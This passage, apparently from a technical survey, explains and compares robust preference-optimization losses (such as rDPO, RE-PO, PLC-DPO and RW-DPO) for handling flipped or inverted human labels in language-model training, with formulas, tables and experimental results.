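| RE-PO, $q = 0.9$ | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| RE-PO, $q = 0.5$ | 0 | 0 |
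| RE-PO, $q = 0.1$ | −0.10 | −0.43 |

RE-PO halves the weight of a label from a mostly reliable labeler if the label conflicts with the model's prediction. It gives no weight to labels from someone who guesses, and it trains the model toward the opposite of an inverted labeler's choices.

DPO starts from a neutral point because the model in training begins as a copy of the reference model, so every margin is zero and every $p_i$ is 0.5. Each $w_i$ then equals the starting reliability, which Cao and colleagues choose between 0.5 and 1 and set to 0.9 in their main experiments. A value above 0.5 makes the first updates follow the recorded labels, so the majority of labels again determines the direction of training. At exactly 0.5, the gradient would be zero on every pair and the model would never change.

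From there, the estimated reliability of an inverted labeler can fall quickly. Suppose the model has learned from other people's labels to score the response this labeler rejected two points above the one they chose in every pair. If the model stays the same and each update uses all of the labeler's labels, the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.55, then to 0.14 and 0.02.

Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities from any starting value between 0 and 1. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that already gives the correct probability for every noise-free preference. Such a model has the right direction, so the proof does not show that RE-PO can resolve the sign ambiguity. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to treat the wrong labels as reliable. They started from models already trained to follow instructions,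 which makes this less likely.

To test whether they could recover annotators' reliability, Cao and colleagues added known amounts of noise to copies of UltraFeedback and trained a small Qwen model. They used GPT-4o's judgments as the true labels. The estimates closely followed the true reliability, both for one simulated annotator and for a pair in which only one became noisier. They present this as a test of noise and don't discuss an annotator who is wrong more often than right.

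### Results with language models

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. They report win rates corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. Adding RE-PO to DPO raised the win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for a Mistral model and from 40.8% to 44.1% for a Llama model. Adding it to three other training losses also improved results for both models, although label smoothing, which assumes the same error rate for every label, sometimes did better.

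These results don't test whether RE-PO can find bad labelers, because the training data had no labeler IDs and Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one annotator. The improvement must come from reducing the weight of individual labels that conflict with the model's predictions. In one such pair, the prompt asks for only the number of a topic category. Both responses give the right number, but the "chosen" one continues with a long series of unrelated questions and answers, while the "rejected" one adds only a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that this label was correct.

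The gain depends on the settings. The Mistral model improved by seven points with a starting reliability of 0.9 and the batch update of one tenth. Other values of either setting gave win rates of 30.1% to 33.4%, still above ordinary DPO. Cao and colleagues report that their chosen settings did best on this benchmark, so seven points may be an optimistic estimate.

MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences, provides a more relevant test because it identifies its 227 annotators. RE-PO again did better than DPO, by 31.8% to 28.8% for Mistral and 41.1% to 36.7% for Llama. The gains were similar with a different AI judge. Most annotators' estimated reliability was close to 1, but some annotators' was much lower. This pattern remained when Cao and colleagues changed the starting reliability.

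It isn't clear how much the IDs contributed to these gains, because Cao and colleagues didn't compare RE-PO with a version that ignores who gave each label. Such a version had already improved results on the data without IDs. They also don't report checking the low-rated annotators against known answers. Some of these annotators may have been careless or misread the instructions, while others may have had unusual tastes or been careful enough to reject fluent wrong answers that most of their colleagues preferred.

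## What do robust training losses do with inverted labels?

Robust training losses change how much each label affects a language model. Some apply the same correction to every label, based on an overall flip rate. Others discard, weaken or reverse labels that the model contradicts during training. None requires labeler IDs or more than one label per pair. The best ones keep performance steady under random flips, even though their corrections miss most of the flipped labels. They protect much less against flips that follow a pattern.

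In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured the harm from flipped labels using a small T5 model. They treated a larger reward model's scores as the truth and corrupted the labels by flipping them at random, making choices more erratic when scores were close, or adding random error to the scores. At the same flip rate, all three methods did similar harm. Below a flip rate of 30%, raising the rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. The win rate fell much faster above 40%. A stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model didn't help, and more dropout (randomly disabling parts of the network) made results worse.

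In a newer test, reported in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, some with randomly flipped labels. A reward model then compared its responses with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels. A score of 50% means it rated the two models equally good. Plain DPO scored 45.9% with 10% of the labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

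### One correction for every label

Let $m$ be the margin in favor of the recorded label and $p = \sigma(m)$ the probability that the model gives to that label. If every label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the recorded label should appear with probability $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$. The exact loss is the negative logarithm of this. In 2023, Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed a simpler loss called conservative DPO (cDPO):

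$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log p - \varepsilon \log(1-p)$$

The cDPO loss is label smoothing with one assumed flip probability, $\varepsilon$, for the whole dataset. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that it is an upper bound on the exact loss. For a single label, the cDPO loss is lowest at $p = 1-\varepsilon$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, training raises the margin to 1.39 and no further. This limits both the damage from an inverted label and what the model learns from a correct one.

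cDPO also weakens a signal that the flips have already weakened. In the earlier example, 20% random flips cut the learned margin from 2.2 to 1.05. cDPO in effect mixes in another 20% of reversed labels, which cuts it further, to 0.59.

Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss that, averaged over the flips, equals the DPO loss on clean labels. Let $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ be the DPO loss and $L$ the new one. If the correct label has margin $m$, training sees that label with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and its opposite with probability $\varepsilon$, so $L$ must satisfy:

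$$(1-\varepsilon)L(m) + \varepsilon L(-m) = \ell(m)$$

The same equation must hold with $m$ and $-m$ exchanged. Multiplying the first equation by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, gives the loss they call robust DPO (rDPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With enough data, rDPO recovers the full margin of 2.2 in the example without identifying which labels are wrong. DPO pushes the margin $m$ toward the recorded label with strength $\sigma(-m)$. cDPO subtracts $\varepsilon$ from that push, and rDPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, an inverted label at a margin of −2 gets a push of 0.88 under DPO, 0.68 under cDPO and 1.21 under rDPO. rDPO trains harder on that wrong label than DPO does, but it also trains harder on the correct labels of similar pairs,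 and it depends on those to outweigh the wrong one.

Luo and colleagues gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate. With 30% of labels flipped, rDPO scored 40.0%, recovering about a third of the drop in score caused by the flips. cDPO scored 29.9%, worse than plain DPO.

### What happens near a flip rate of one half

The division by $1-2\varepsilon$ makes rDPO unstable as the flip rate approaches 50%. Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for a simplified language model with $d$ parameters and $n$ pairs, that the error grows no faster than $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$. Keeping this bound constant takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs:

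| Flip rate | Multiplier on the recorded label's loss | Multiplier on the opposite label's loss | Error bound, relative to no flips | Pairs needed for the same bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1.25 | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 1.75 | −0.75 | 2.5 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 3 | −2 | 5 | 25 times |
| 45% | 5.5 | −4.5 | 10 | 100 times |
| 49% | 25.5 | −24.5 | 50 | 2,500 times |

For example, a pair whose correct label has a margin of 2 has a clean DPO loss of 0.13. At a flip rate of 45%, its rDPO loss is −8.87 if the recorded label is correct and 11.13 if it is flipped. These losses average close to 0.13 only over a great many pairs.

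At a flip rate of exactly 50%, the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero. Above 50%, the formula is defined again. At 90%, the recorded label's multiplier is −0.125 and the opposite label's is 1.125, so rDPO would reverse the whole dataset. Chowdhury and colleagues consider only rates below 50%. They assume the rate is known but suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice.

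### Discarding labels or limiting their push

A loss that assumes a single flip rate can't separate wrong labels from right ones. Other losses use the model's own margin on each pair as evidence of whether its label is correct.

ROPO, the method by Liang and colleagues, alternates between training and filtering. The developer decides in advance what share of the pairs to discard, and the filter removes those with the highest losses. If 10% of 10,000 labels are wrong and the developer discards 20%, at least half of the 2,000 discarded labels are correct. ROPO also generates new responses to make up for information lost with the discarded prompts.

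Filtering by the ordinary DPO loss works poorly, because clean and flipped labels can have similar losses. Liang and colleagues give an example with 30% flips and pairs on which labelers prefer the better response 60% of the time. The DPO loss reliably separates a clean label from a flipped one only if the model's predictions are within four percentage points of their final values. ROPO therefore trains with a different push:

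$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\;\sigma(-m)\,\big[1 + \alpha\,\sigma(m)\big]$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how much ROPO reduces the push from labels with strongly negative margins. With $\alpha = 10$, a label at a margin of −2 has a push of 0.64, compared with 0.88 under DPO. At −6, the push falls to 0.34, while DPO's rises to almost 1. The push never becomes negative, so ROPO never reverses a label.

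Liang and colleagues report that ROPO's win rate fell by at most 4% when 40% of the labels were artificially flipped. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares ROPO with DPO trained on the same data. On Nectar, a relatively clean dataset, ROPO won only 26% of the comparisons, but it won 57% with 20% of the labels flipped and 69% with 30% flipped. Discarding labels may therefore do harm when few of them are wrong.

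Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat wrong labels as rare outliers. Their method, R3M, adds a shift $\delta$ to each pair's margin and charges a penalty of $\lambda|\delta|$ for it:

$$-\log\sigma(m+\delta) + \lambda|\delta|$$

Minimizing this over $\delta$ leaves the shift at zero if the label's DPO push is below $\lambda$. Otherwise the shift grows until the push equals $\lambda$, so R3M caps the push of every label at $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.3$, a wrong label at a margin of −2 still trains the model in the wrong direction, but with about a third of the usual strength. Bukharin and colleagues prove that the method finds the outliers and learns the right scores if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the dataset. This means the share of wrong labels must shrink as the dataset grows, for example from 100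 in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million. There is no reason to expect that in real data when a company collects more labels.

The *Hölder-DPO* loss is redescending, which means that a label's influence is not only capped but falls back toward zero as the model contradicts the label more strongly. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) reports that none of the earlier DPO variants it analyzes has this property. The method also estimates the share of wrong labels and identifies likely ones without a clean validation set. Removing those pairs improved the results of other training methods too.

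### Predicting flips from features of the pair

Xu and colleagues use the exact loss for random flips but give each pair its own flip probability. Their method is called flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO). Its push on a label is:

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p\,(1-p)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)}$$

This update is the same as RE-PO's, except that the flip probability $\varepsilon$ depends on the pair instead of the labeler. The update therefore also reverses direction when $\varepsilon$ is above 0.5.

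A logistic regression predicts $\varepsilon$ from the responses' lengths, their perplexity (how poorly the model predicts the text) and the model's scores for them. For each of these, it uses the average of the two responses and the size of the difference between them, but not which response has the larger value. FA-DPO can therefore learn that labels are often wrong when one response is much longer than the other, but not that they are often wrong when the labeler chose the longer one. This means it can't learn the pattern produced by a preference for long or fluent wrong answers.

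The theory also has a gap. Xu and colleagues prove that FA-DPO learns the same preferences as training on clean labels would if it is given the correct flip probabilities, and that the regression finds those probabilities if the language model already predicts the clean preferences. In practice the method must learn both together, and neither proof covers this. On the HH Golden dataset with 20% flips, its accuracy at ranking clean test pairs was 77% to 85% when both started training at once, and 97% to 99% when the flip model started first.

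The experiments come closer to systematic inversion than most. Xu and colleagues built an artificial flip model from the same kinds of features and flipped every label whose flip probability exceeded 80%. The flips were therefore concentrated on recognizable pairs. FA-DPO could see only the length features, but these predicted the artificial flip probabilities well, with a correlation of 0.94. This table shows accuracy on clean test pairs with 40% of the training labels flipped:

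| Model and dataset | DPO | ROPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH Golden | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |

Methods that treat flips as random couldn't match these large gains. But the test favored FA-DPO, because it used the same type of formula that had generated the flips and one of the same features.

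### Sorting labels into clean, flipped and tied

PLC-DPO (posterior label correction) adds a third possibility, a tie. Cho and colleagues standardize each margin by subtracting the recent average and dividing by the recent standard deviation, which gives $z$. They then calculate a score for each state:

$$s_{\text{clean}} = \log \pi_{\text{clean}} + \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad s_{\text{flip}} = \log \pi_{\text{flip}} - \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad s_{\text{tie}} = \log \pi_{\text{tie}} - \frac{|z|}{\tau_2}$$

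The $\pi$ values are starting weights, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ control how sharply the states separate. A softmax turns the scores into three weights that add up to one. The loss uses these weights to mix ordinary DPO, DPO on the reversed label, and a term that pulls the margin toward zero. The model first trains with ordinary DPO, and afterwards the correction is strongest where one state clearly dominates.

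Because PLC-DPO subtracts the average margin, $z$ can be negative even when the model agrees with the label. Suppose the margins average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. A pair with a margin of 0.2 then has a $z$ of −0.8, although its positive margin means the model agrees with the label. If the three starting weights are equal, the method's default settings give "flipped" a weight of 85% for this pair.

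Cho and colleagues tested whether flipped labels get higher "flipped" weights. When they flipped 20% of labels at random, the average weight was 0.47 on the flipped labels and 0.20 on the others. When they instead flipped pairs they describe as hard, at a rate of 5%, the average was 0.07 on the flipped labels and 0.28 on the others. A randomly chosen flipped label got a higher weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one only 29% of the time (chance is 50%). This figure rose to chance level at a 20% flip rate and to 59% at 30%. On hard pairs, the model apparently agreed with the wrong labels more than with the others, as it would if it had learned a shared inversion.

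PLC-DPO still did well by other measures. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, it won 60.5% of comparisons with DPO on average. RE-PO won 49.2%, so it was no better than DPO in these tests. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the pairs with pairs of equally rated responses, PLC-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons with DPO, and RE-PO won 51.6%.

### A reliability weight for every label

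Luo and colleagues' method, reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO), gives every label its own weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The recorded label then has this probability:

$$P(\text{recorded label}) = w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of 1/2 makes the label irrelevant and a weight of 0 reverses it. This is the same formula as in FA-DPO, with $w = 1-\varepsilon$, but each label's weight can now vary independently. Without a further restriction, the best fit would set $w = 0$ for every label that conflicts with the model's ranking, so training would only reinforce the rankings the model already produces.

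RW-DPO therefore charges a penalty for lowering a weight. With $u = -\log w$, which is zero for a fully trusted label, the penalty is:

$$\varrho(u) = \begin{cases} \lambda u - \dfrac{u^2}{2a} & \text{if } u \le a\lambda \\[2mm] \dfrac{a\lambda^2}{2} & \text{if } u > a\lambda \end{cases}$$

The constants $\lambda$ and $a$ set the penalty's shape. Its slope starts at $\lambda$, so lowering a label's weight doesn't reduce the total loss when the model contradicts the label only mildly. The slope then falls and reaches zero at $u = a\lambda$. Beyond that point the penalty is constant, so a weight can drop to zero without increasing it, and the penalty for reversing a label is finite.

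Training alternates between the model and the weights. To update the weights, RW-DPO:

1. Divides each margin by a robust estimate of the margins' standard deviation to get $z$. It doesn't subtract the average, so a negative $z$ always means that the model contradicts the label.
2. Calculates the agreement $g = \tanh(z/2)$, which runs from −1 to 1, and the slope of the penalty at the current weight, $s = \max(0,\ \lambda + \tfrac{1}{a}\log w)$.
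3. Sets $w = 1$ if $g \ge -s/(2+s)$. If $g$ is lower, it sets

$$w = \frac{s\,(1-g)}{2\,|g|\,(1+s)}$$

which is zero if the slope is zero.

Suppose the model contradicts a label by two standard deviations, so $z = -2$ and $g = -0.76$. With the settings that Luo and colleagues used for their language model ($\lambda = 1.34$ and $a = 3.96$), the weight falls to 0.66 in the first update and settles at 0.64. If the standard deviation is 1, this reduces the label's push from 0.88 to 0.07. Under these settings, no weight can fall below 0.54, so RW-DPO never reverses a label. With $\lambda = 1.72$ and $a = 0.70$, the weight in the example keeps falling until it reaches zero, and the model trains on the opposite label.

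The penalty also favors one of the two mirror-image solutions, because it is smaller for reversing a minority of the labels than for reversing the majority. Training also begins with plain DPO, so the recorded labels set the initial direction.

The methods differ mainly in what they do with a suspicious label and what they take for granted:

| Method | Treatment of a suspicious label | Main assumption |
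|---|---|---|
| cDPO | Weakens it like every other label | One known flip rate for all pairs |
| rDPO | Strengthens it like every other label | One known flip rate for all pairs |
| ROPO | Weakens it, then may discard it | The labels with the highest losses are wrong |
| R3M | Limits its push | Wrong labels are rare outliers |
| Hölder-DPO | Reduces its influence toward zero | Strongly contradicted labels are wrong |
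| FA-DPO | Weakens or reverses it | Length, perplexity and scores predict flips |
| PLC-DPO | Mixes in the reversed label or a tie | Low margins, relative to the average, reveal flips |
| RW-DPO | Weakens it and, with some settings, reverses it | Most labels are right and the first DPO fit has roughly the right direction |

### How much a single label can reveal

Luo and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any method with one label per pair. Suppose we know the true margin $d$ between two responses, and the label on the pair is equally likely to be flipped or not. The best possible guess about whether it is flipped is wrong with this probability:

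$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, honest labelers choose the worse response 27% of the time at a reward margin of 1, 12% at a margin of 2 and 1.8% at a margin of 4. These choices look just like flipped labels.

When fewer labels are flipped, a label that favors the worse response is less likely to be a flip. If 10% of labels are flipped and the true margin is 2, only 45% of the labels that favor the worse response are flips. The other 55% are unflipped labels that favor it by chance. At a margin of 4, 86% are flips. A method that reversed every label contradicting a perfect reward model would therefore corrupt more labels than it fixed at a margin of 2.

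Finding every flip is even harder, because it requires margins of about the natural logarithm of the number of pairs. For 19,852 pairs, that margin is 9.9, which means honest labelers would choose the better response 99.995% of the time, and few real comparisons are that clear.

### Flips that follow a feature

Luo and colleagues also ran simulations in which quality is a weighted sum of features, so they could separate two kinds of error. A model can get the overall size of the margins wrong, or it can give the features the wrong relative weights. They measure the second error as the angle between the learned and true weight vectors.

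With random flips, DPO's average angle was about 22 degrees, and no robust method improved on it by more than a degree. The flips had shrunk the margins without changing the direction of the learned preferences. RW-DPO mainly corrected the size of the margins, cutting the overall relative error from 0.63 to 0.38.

In another simulation, flips were more common on pairs with a high value of a feature unrelated to quality. When the features had a skewed distribution, these flips turned the model in the wrong direction:

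| Flip rate | DPO | rDPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16° | 16° | 14° |
| 20% | 24° | 24° | 22° |
| 30% | 37° | 37° | 36° |
| 40% | 58° | 58° | 59° |

Training on the correct labels gave an angle of 9 degrees. rDPO didn't change the direction, because an average correction for the flip rate doesn't depend on which pairs have flipped. RW-DPO had the smallest error of the robust methods on average, but it removed only a small part of the harm, and none at 40%.

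Luo and colleagues describe a worse case, in which RW-DPO fails even when only a minority of labels are flipped. Suppose labelers judge by a slightly wrong standard, such as quality plus a bonus for fluency. Their labels are inverted only on pairs where this standard and the right one disagree. Plain DPO learns the labelers' standard because it fits all the clear labels, including the inverted ones. RW-DPO starts from that model and stays near it, since hardly any labels contradict it. Shared inversions work the same way.

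RW-DPO did best in a simulation where annotators made mistakes on easy pairs, such as clicking the wrong button. The simulation flipped 5% or 10% of the labels, all on pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5. RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones, and 91% of its flags were right. PLC-DPO flagged 99% of the flipped labels but also 15% of the correct ones, so only 35% of its flags were right. A simple method that drops the worst-fitting labels did about as well as RW-DPO. It flagged 94% of the flipped labels, and 95% of its flags were right.

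### Steady win rates without good detection

On the language model, where the flips were random, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO both scored above 50% at every flip rate. These are the win rates against DPO trained on the original labels, after two passes through the data:

| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
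| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO achieved this while flagging only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. Its flags were right 24% of the time at a flip rate of 10%, 40% at 20% and 50% at 30%. This is better than flagging at random, which would be right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, but much worse than in the simulation with clear mistakes.

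PLC-DPO did equally well, even though its correction fell evenly on flipped and unflipped labels when Luo and colleagues recalculated its weights from the final model. Cho and colleagues had found some selectivity with a larger model and weights recorded during training, so selectivity may depend on the model or on when it is measured.

Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped, so something other than label repair must explain much of their gain. They may simply change the model faster. After one pass through the unflipped data, RW-DPO's win rate was 48.8% and PLC-DPO's was 48.5%, while DPO's was 37.8% and reached 50% only after the second pass. It was also only in the second pass that the two methods' win rates held steady as labels were flipped. After one pass, RW-DPO's win rate fell from 48.8% without flips to 31.6% with 30% of labels flipped.

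The two methods with the best win rates, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, were the worst at ranking clean test pairs. With 30% flips and two passes, they ranked 61.2% and 61.0% of the pairs correctly, compared with 65.3% for DPO and 66.9% for cDPO. A single reward model judged the responses, so the win rates partly depend on which model was used. When Cho and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeat some of their own comparisons, it also chose PLC-DPO over DPO, 57% of the time on one benchmark and 61% on another.

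### Tests on labels that nobody flipped on purpose

Most of the tests above use random artificial flips, which match what these losses assume. The patterned flips in the experiments by Xu, Luo, Cho and their colleagues are also artificial. A few results come from unaltered data, where any inversions are real but unknown.

On the original UltraFeedback labels, FA-DPO ranked 73.1% of test pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for DPO. But their win rates were practically the same, at 66.9% and 67.0%, so the large advantage FA-DPO had with artificial flips didn't carry over to the quality of its responses.

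Cho and colleagues trained on the original HH-RLHF, where PLC-DPO won 56.5% of comparisons with DPO. The dataset's responses are old, and many are worse than what the model could already write. Every method eventually made the model worse, but PLC-DPO did so later than the others. PLC-DPO may have done better because it learned less from poor responses, whether or not their labels were inverted.

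MultiPref has labels from several people for each pair. A trained PLC-DPO model gave its unanimous pairs an average "tie" weight of 0.081, compared with 0.090 for pairs where people disagreed and 0.100 for pairs that most people called a tie. The weights rise in the right order, but the differences are small, and the weights measure ambiguity rather than inversion.

*Hölder-DPO* found significant noise in HH-RLHF, but there is no list of that dataset's wrong labels to check the finding against. The scoring bug in UltraFeedback would allow a more realistic test. Developers know roughly which responses got a top score by mistake, so they could train on the faulty scores and see whether a loss weakens or reverses those labels.

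## Which methods catch which inversions, and when is outside evidence needed?

Methods that use only the recorded labels can cope with random flips and can correct labelers whose labels are inverted. They can't detect an inversion that all the labelers share, because the labels then agree and a model can fit them all. Finding a shared inversion takes outside evidence, meaning judgments that don't come from the same labelers.

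### Three datasets with the same flip rate

Suppose three datasets each have 20% inverted labels:

- In the random-flip dataset, every label has a 20% chance of being inverted, whoever gives it.
- In the inverted-labeler dataset, one labeler in five gets every pair wrong and the others get every pair right. A program assigns the pairs at random to people from a large pool.
- In the shared-inversion dataset, all labelers are wrong on the 20% of pairs where the worse response sounds more confident, and right on the rest.

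With five labels per pair, a majority vote is right on 94% of pairs in the random-flip dataset. It does equally well in the inverted-labeler dataset, because a pair is as likely to get three or more inverted labelers as three or more random flips. In the shared-inversion dataset, all five labelers agree on every pair and are right on 80%.

Dawid–Skene can't improve on the majority vote when flips are random, because all labelers are equally accurate and get the same weight. In the inverted-labeler dataset, it labels every pair correctly. Its initial estimates, based on vote shares, are 84% accuracy for a reliable labeler and 36% for an inverted one. Weights based on these estimates are enough to get every pair right, even one labeled by five inverted labelers. In the shared-inversion dataset, it estimates everyone's accuracy at 100% and keeps the majority's wrong labels.

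Signed trust works with one label per pair. When flips are random, it gives every labeler about the same positive value. In the inverted-labeler dataset, it gives a fifth of the labelers a negative value and reverses their labels, provided the reliable majority has set the right direction. Identifying the inverted labelers raises the information in each label from 0.28 bits to a full bit. In the shared-inversion dataset, the reward model learns to score the confident wrong responses higher, so everyone's labels match its predictions and every labeler gets a positive value.

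rDPO ignores who gave each label, so the random-flip and inverted-labeler datasets look the same to it. Given the correct flip rate of 20%, it restores the margins in both. In the shared-inversion dataset, the correct flip rate doesn't help, because there are no correct labels on similar pairs to outweigh the wrong ones. rDPO even trains the wrong preference harder than DPO does. At a margin of zero, its push toward the recorded label is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for DPO. DPO's push fades as the margin grows, but rDPO's never falls below 0.33.

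Per-pair weights, as in RW-DPO, reduce the influence of some inverted labels when flips are random or come from a few labelers. They miss a shared inversion once the model has learned the labelers' rule. But a model might learn that correct responses usually win before it learns the exception for confident ones. A method that began correcting labels at that stage could flag the right pairs. Luo and colleagues used plain DPO for only the first 7% of updates to their language model, but all their flips were random, so we can't tell from their experiment whether this would work.

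| Method | Random flips | Inverted labelers | Shared inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five labels | 94% of pairs right | 94% of pairs right | 80% of pairs right |
| Dawid–Skene, five labels | 94% of pairs right | All pairs right | 80% of pairs right |
| Signed trust | Right order, equal trust in everyone | Right order, inverted labels reversed | Wrong order on the affected pairs |
| rDPO | Right order, margins restored | Right order, margins restored | Wrong order on the affected pairs |
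| Per-pair weights | Right order, some flips weakened | Right order, some flips weakened | Wrong order on the affected pairs |

No algorithm could detect the inversions in the last column from the labels alone, because careful labelers would produce exactly the same dataset if the confident responses in those pairs really were better.

Even a milder version of this problem limited the corrections in simulations by Luo and colleagues. The simulations measured relative error, which is the distance between the learned and true feature weights divided by the size of the true weights. With 20% of labels flipped at random, it was 0.56 for DPO, 0.30 for rDPO and 0.29 for RW-DPO, compared with 0.16 for training on correct labels. When the flips followed an unrelated feature with a skewed distribution, the errors were 0.60, 0.46 and 0.39, compared with 0.17. RW-DPO therefore removed about 69% of the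 error that flipped labels added to DPO when the flips were random, but only 49% when they followed a feature. In both cases, RW-DPO mainly corrected the size of the margins.

An inversion that all labelers share can be worse. If the features are spread evenly over a ball and the labelers' shared standard inverts 20% of the labels, they are judging by a direction 36 degrees off the correct one. A model that fits their labels perfectly learns the same error.

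Even these simulations used outside evidence. Luo and colleagues set aside 20% of the pairs, 400 or 1,600 depending on the simulation, and used their correct labels to choose each method's settings. A developer with that many correct labels could use them to look for inversions directly.

### Why common advice misses shared inversions

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends rDPO for a dataset known to have 15% wrong labels. If the rate is unknown, it suggests IPO, whose squared loss pulls every margin toward a fixed target. With 20% random flips, IPO's margin settles at 60% of the target, in the right direction. With a shared inversion, the margin on the affected pairs reaches the full target in the wrong direction.

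The guide also suggests three ways to clean the data. The first is to drop pairs with less than 70% agreement. If agreement means the share of labelers who chose the more popular response, this removes every three-to-two split. In the random-flip dataset, those splits are about 26% of the pairs, and the majority is right on 99% of the pairs that remain. In the shared-inversion dataset, agreement is always 100%, so the filter removes nothing.

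The other two suggestions are to discard labels that a reward model contradicts and to relabel the pairs about which the model is least certain. A reward model trained on the same labels would reproduce the shared mistakes with high confidence, so neither step would pick out the affected pairs. Even if those pairs were chosen for relabeling, the same labelers would give the same answers.

### What each method needs from the data

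| Method | Labeler IDs | Several labels per pair | Known flip rate | What must be mostly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No | Yes | No | The labels on each pair |
| Dawid–Skene | Yes | Yes | No | The labelers, on average |
| Signed trust | Yes | No, though some overlap helps | No | More reliable labelers than inverted ones |
| rDPO | No | No | Yes | The labels on each kind of pair |
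| Per-pair weights | No | No | No | The labels, and the direction of the first fit |

Few of the public datasets discussed so far meet the requirements for estimating labelers' reliability. HH-RLHF has no labeler IDs, which rules out Dawid–Skene and signed trust. UltraFeedback's original scores all came from GPT-4, so there are no other labelers to compare GPT-4 with. PRISM records who gave each label, which is enough to try signed trust. MultiPref identifies its annotators and has several labels for each pair, so it could support any method in the table that doesn't need a known flip rate. In HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people judged each pair, which is enough for a vote.

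rDPO needs a flip rate from another source, such as an audit. If the 7% and 39% from the audits of HH-RLHF were used as flip rates, rDPO would multiply the recorded label's loss by 1.1 and 2.8, respectively. Correcting for errors that don't exist also makes rDPO less accurate. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, rDPO had a relative error of 0.45 when no labels were flipped, compared with 0.16 for DPO, because all the flip rates available to it were above zero.

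If errors are independent and most labels are right, a developer can also calculate the flip rate from how often labelers agree. This gives the correct 20% in the random-flip dataset but zero in the shared-inversion dataset.

### How many gold questions does it take?

A gold question is a pair whose right answer is known in advance. A developer mixes gold questions with ordinary pairs and counts how many each labeler gets right. Unlike a labeler's agreement with other labelers, this count can show directly that the labeler is wrong more often than right.

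Suppose each labeler is right either 30% or 70% of the time, and we classify them by whether they answer most of the gold questions correctly. With an odd number $n$ of questions, the chance of misclassifying either kind of labeler is:

$$e(n) = \sum_{k=0}^{(n-1)/2} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.7^{k}\, 0.3^{\,n-k}$$

| Gold questions per labeler | Chance of misclassifying a labeler |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16% |
| 15 | 5% |
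| 31 | 1% |
| 55 | 0.1% |

Labelers with more extreme accuracies are easier to tell apart. Five questions are enough to distinguish a labeler who is right 10% of the time from one who is right 90% of the time, with an error rate below 1%. Distinguishing a guesser from a labeler who is right 30% of the time takes nearly 70 questions, even with a 5% error rate.

When inverted labelers are rare, a 1% error rate may still be too high. Suppose 10 of 1,000 labelers are right 30% of the time and the rest are right 70% of the time. After 31 questions each, about 10 inverted labelers and 9 reliable ones would have answered fewer than half correctly. After 55 questions each, only about one reliable labeler would have done so.

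For detecting a shared inversion, the choice of gold questions matters more than their number. If they are all easy pairs with a clear right answer, labelers in the shared-inversion dataset will get every one right. Questions drawn at random would probably include some of the affected pairs. The chance of including none is 33% with five questions and only 1% with 20. A developer should also examine the results by question. If four of 20 questions were affected pairs, every labeler would score a respectable 80%, but they would all miss the same four.

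### Choosing questions with a reward model

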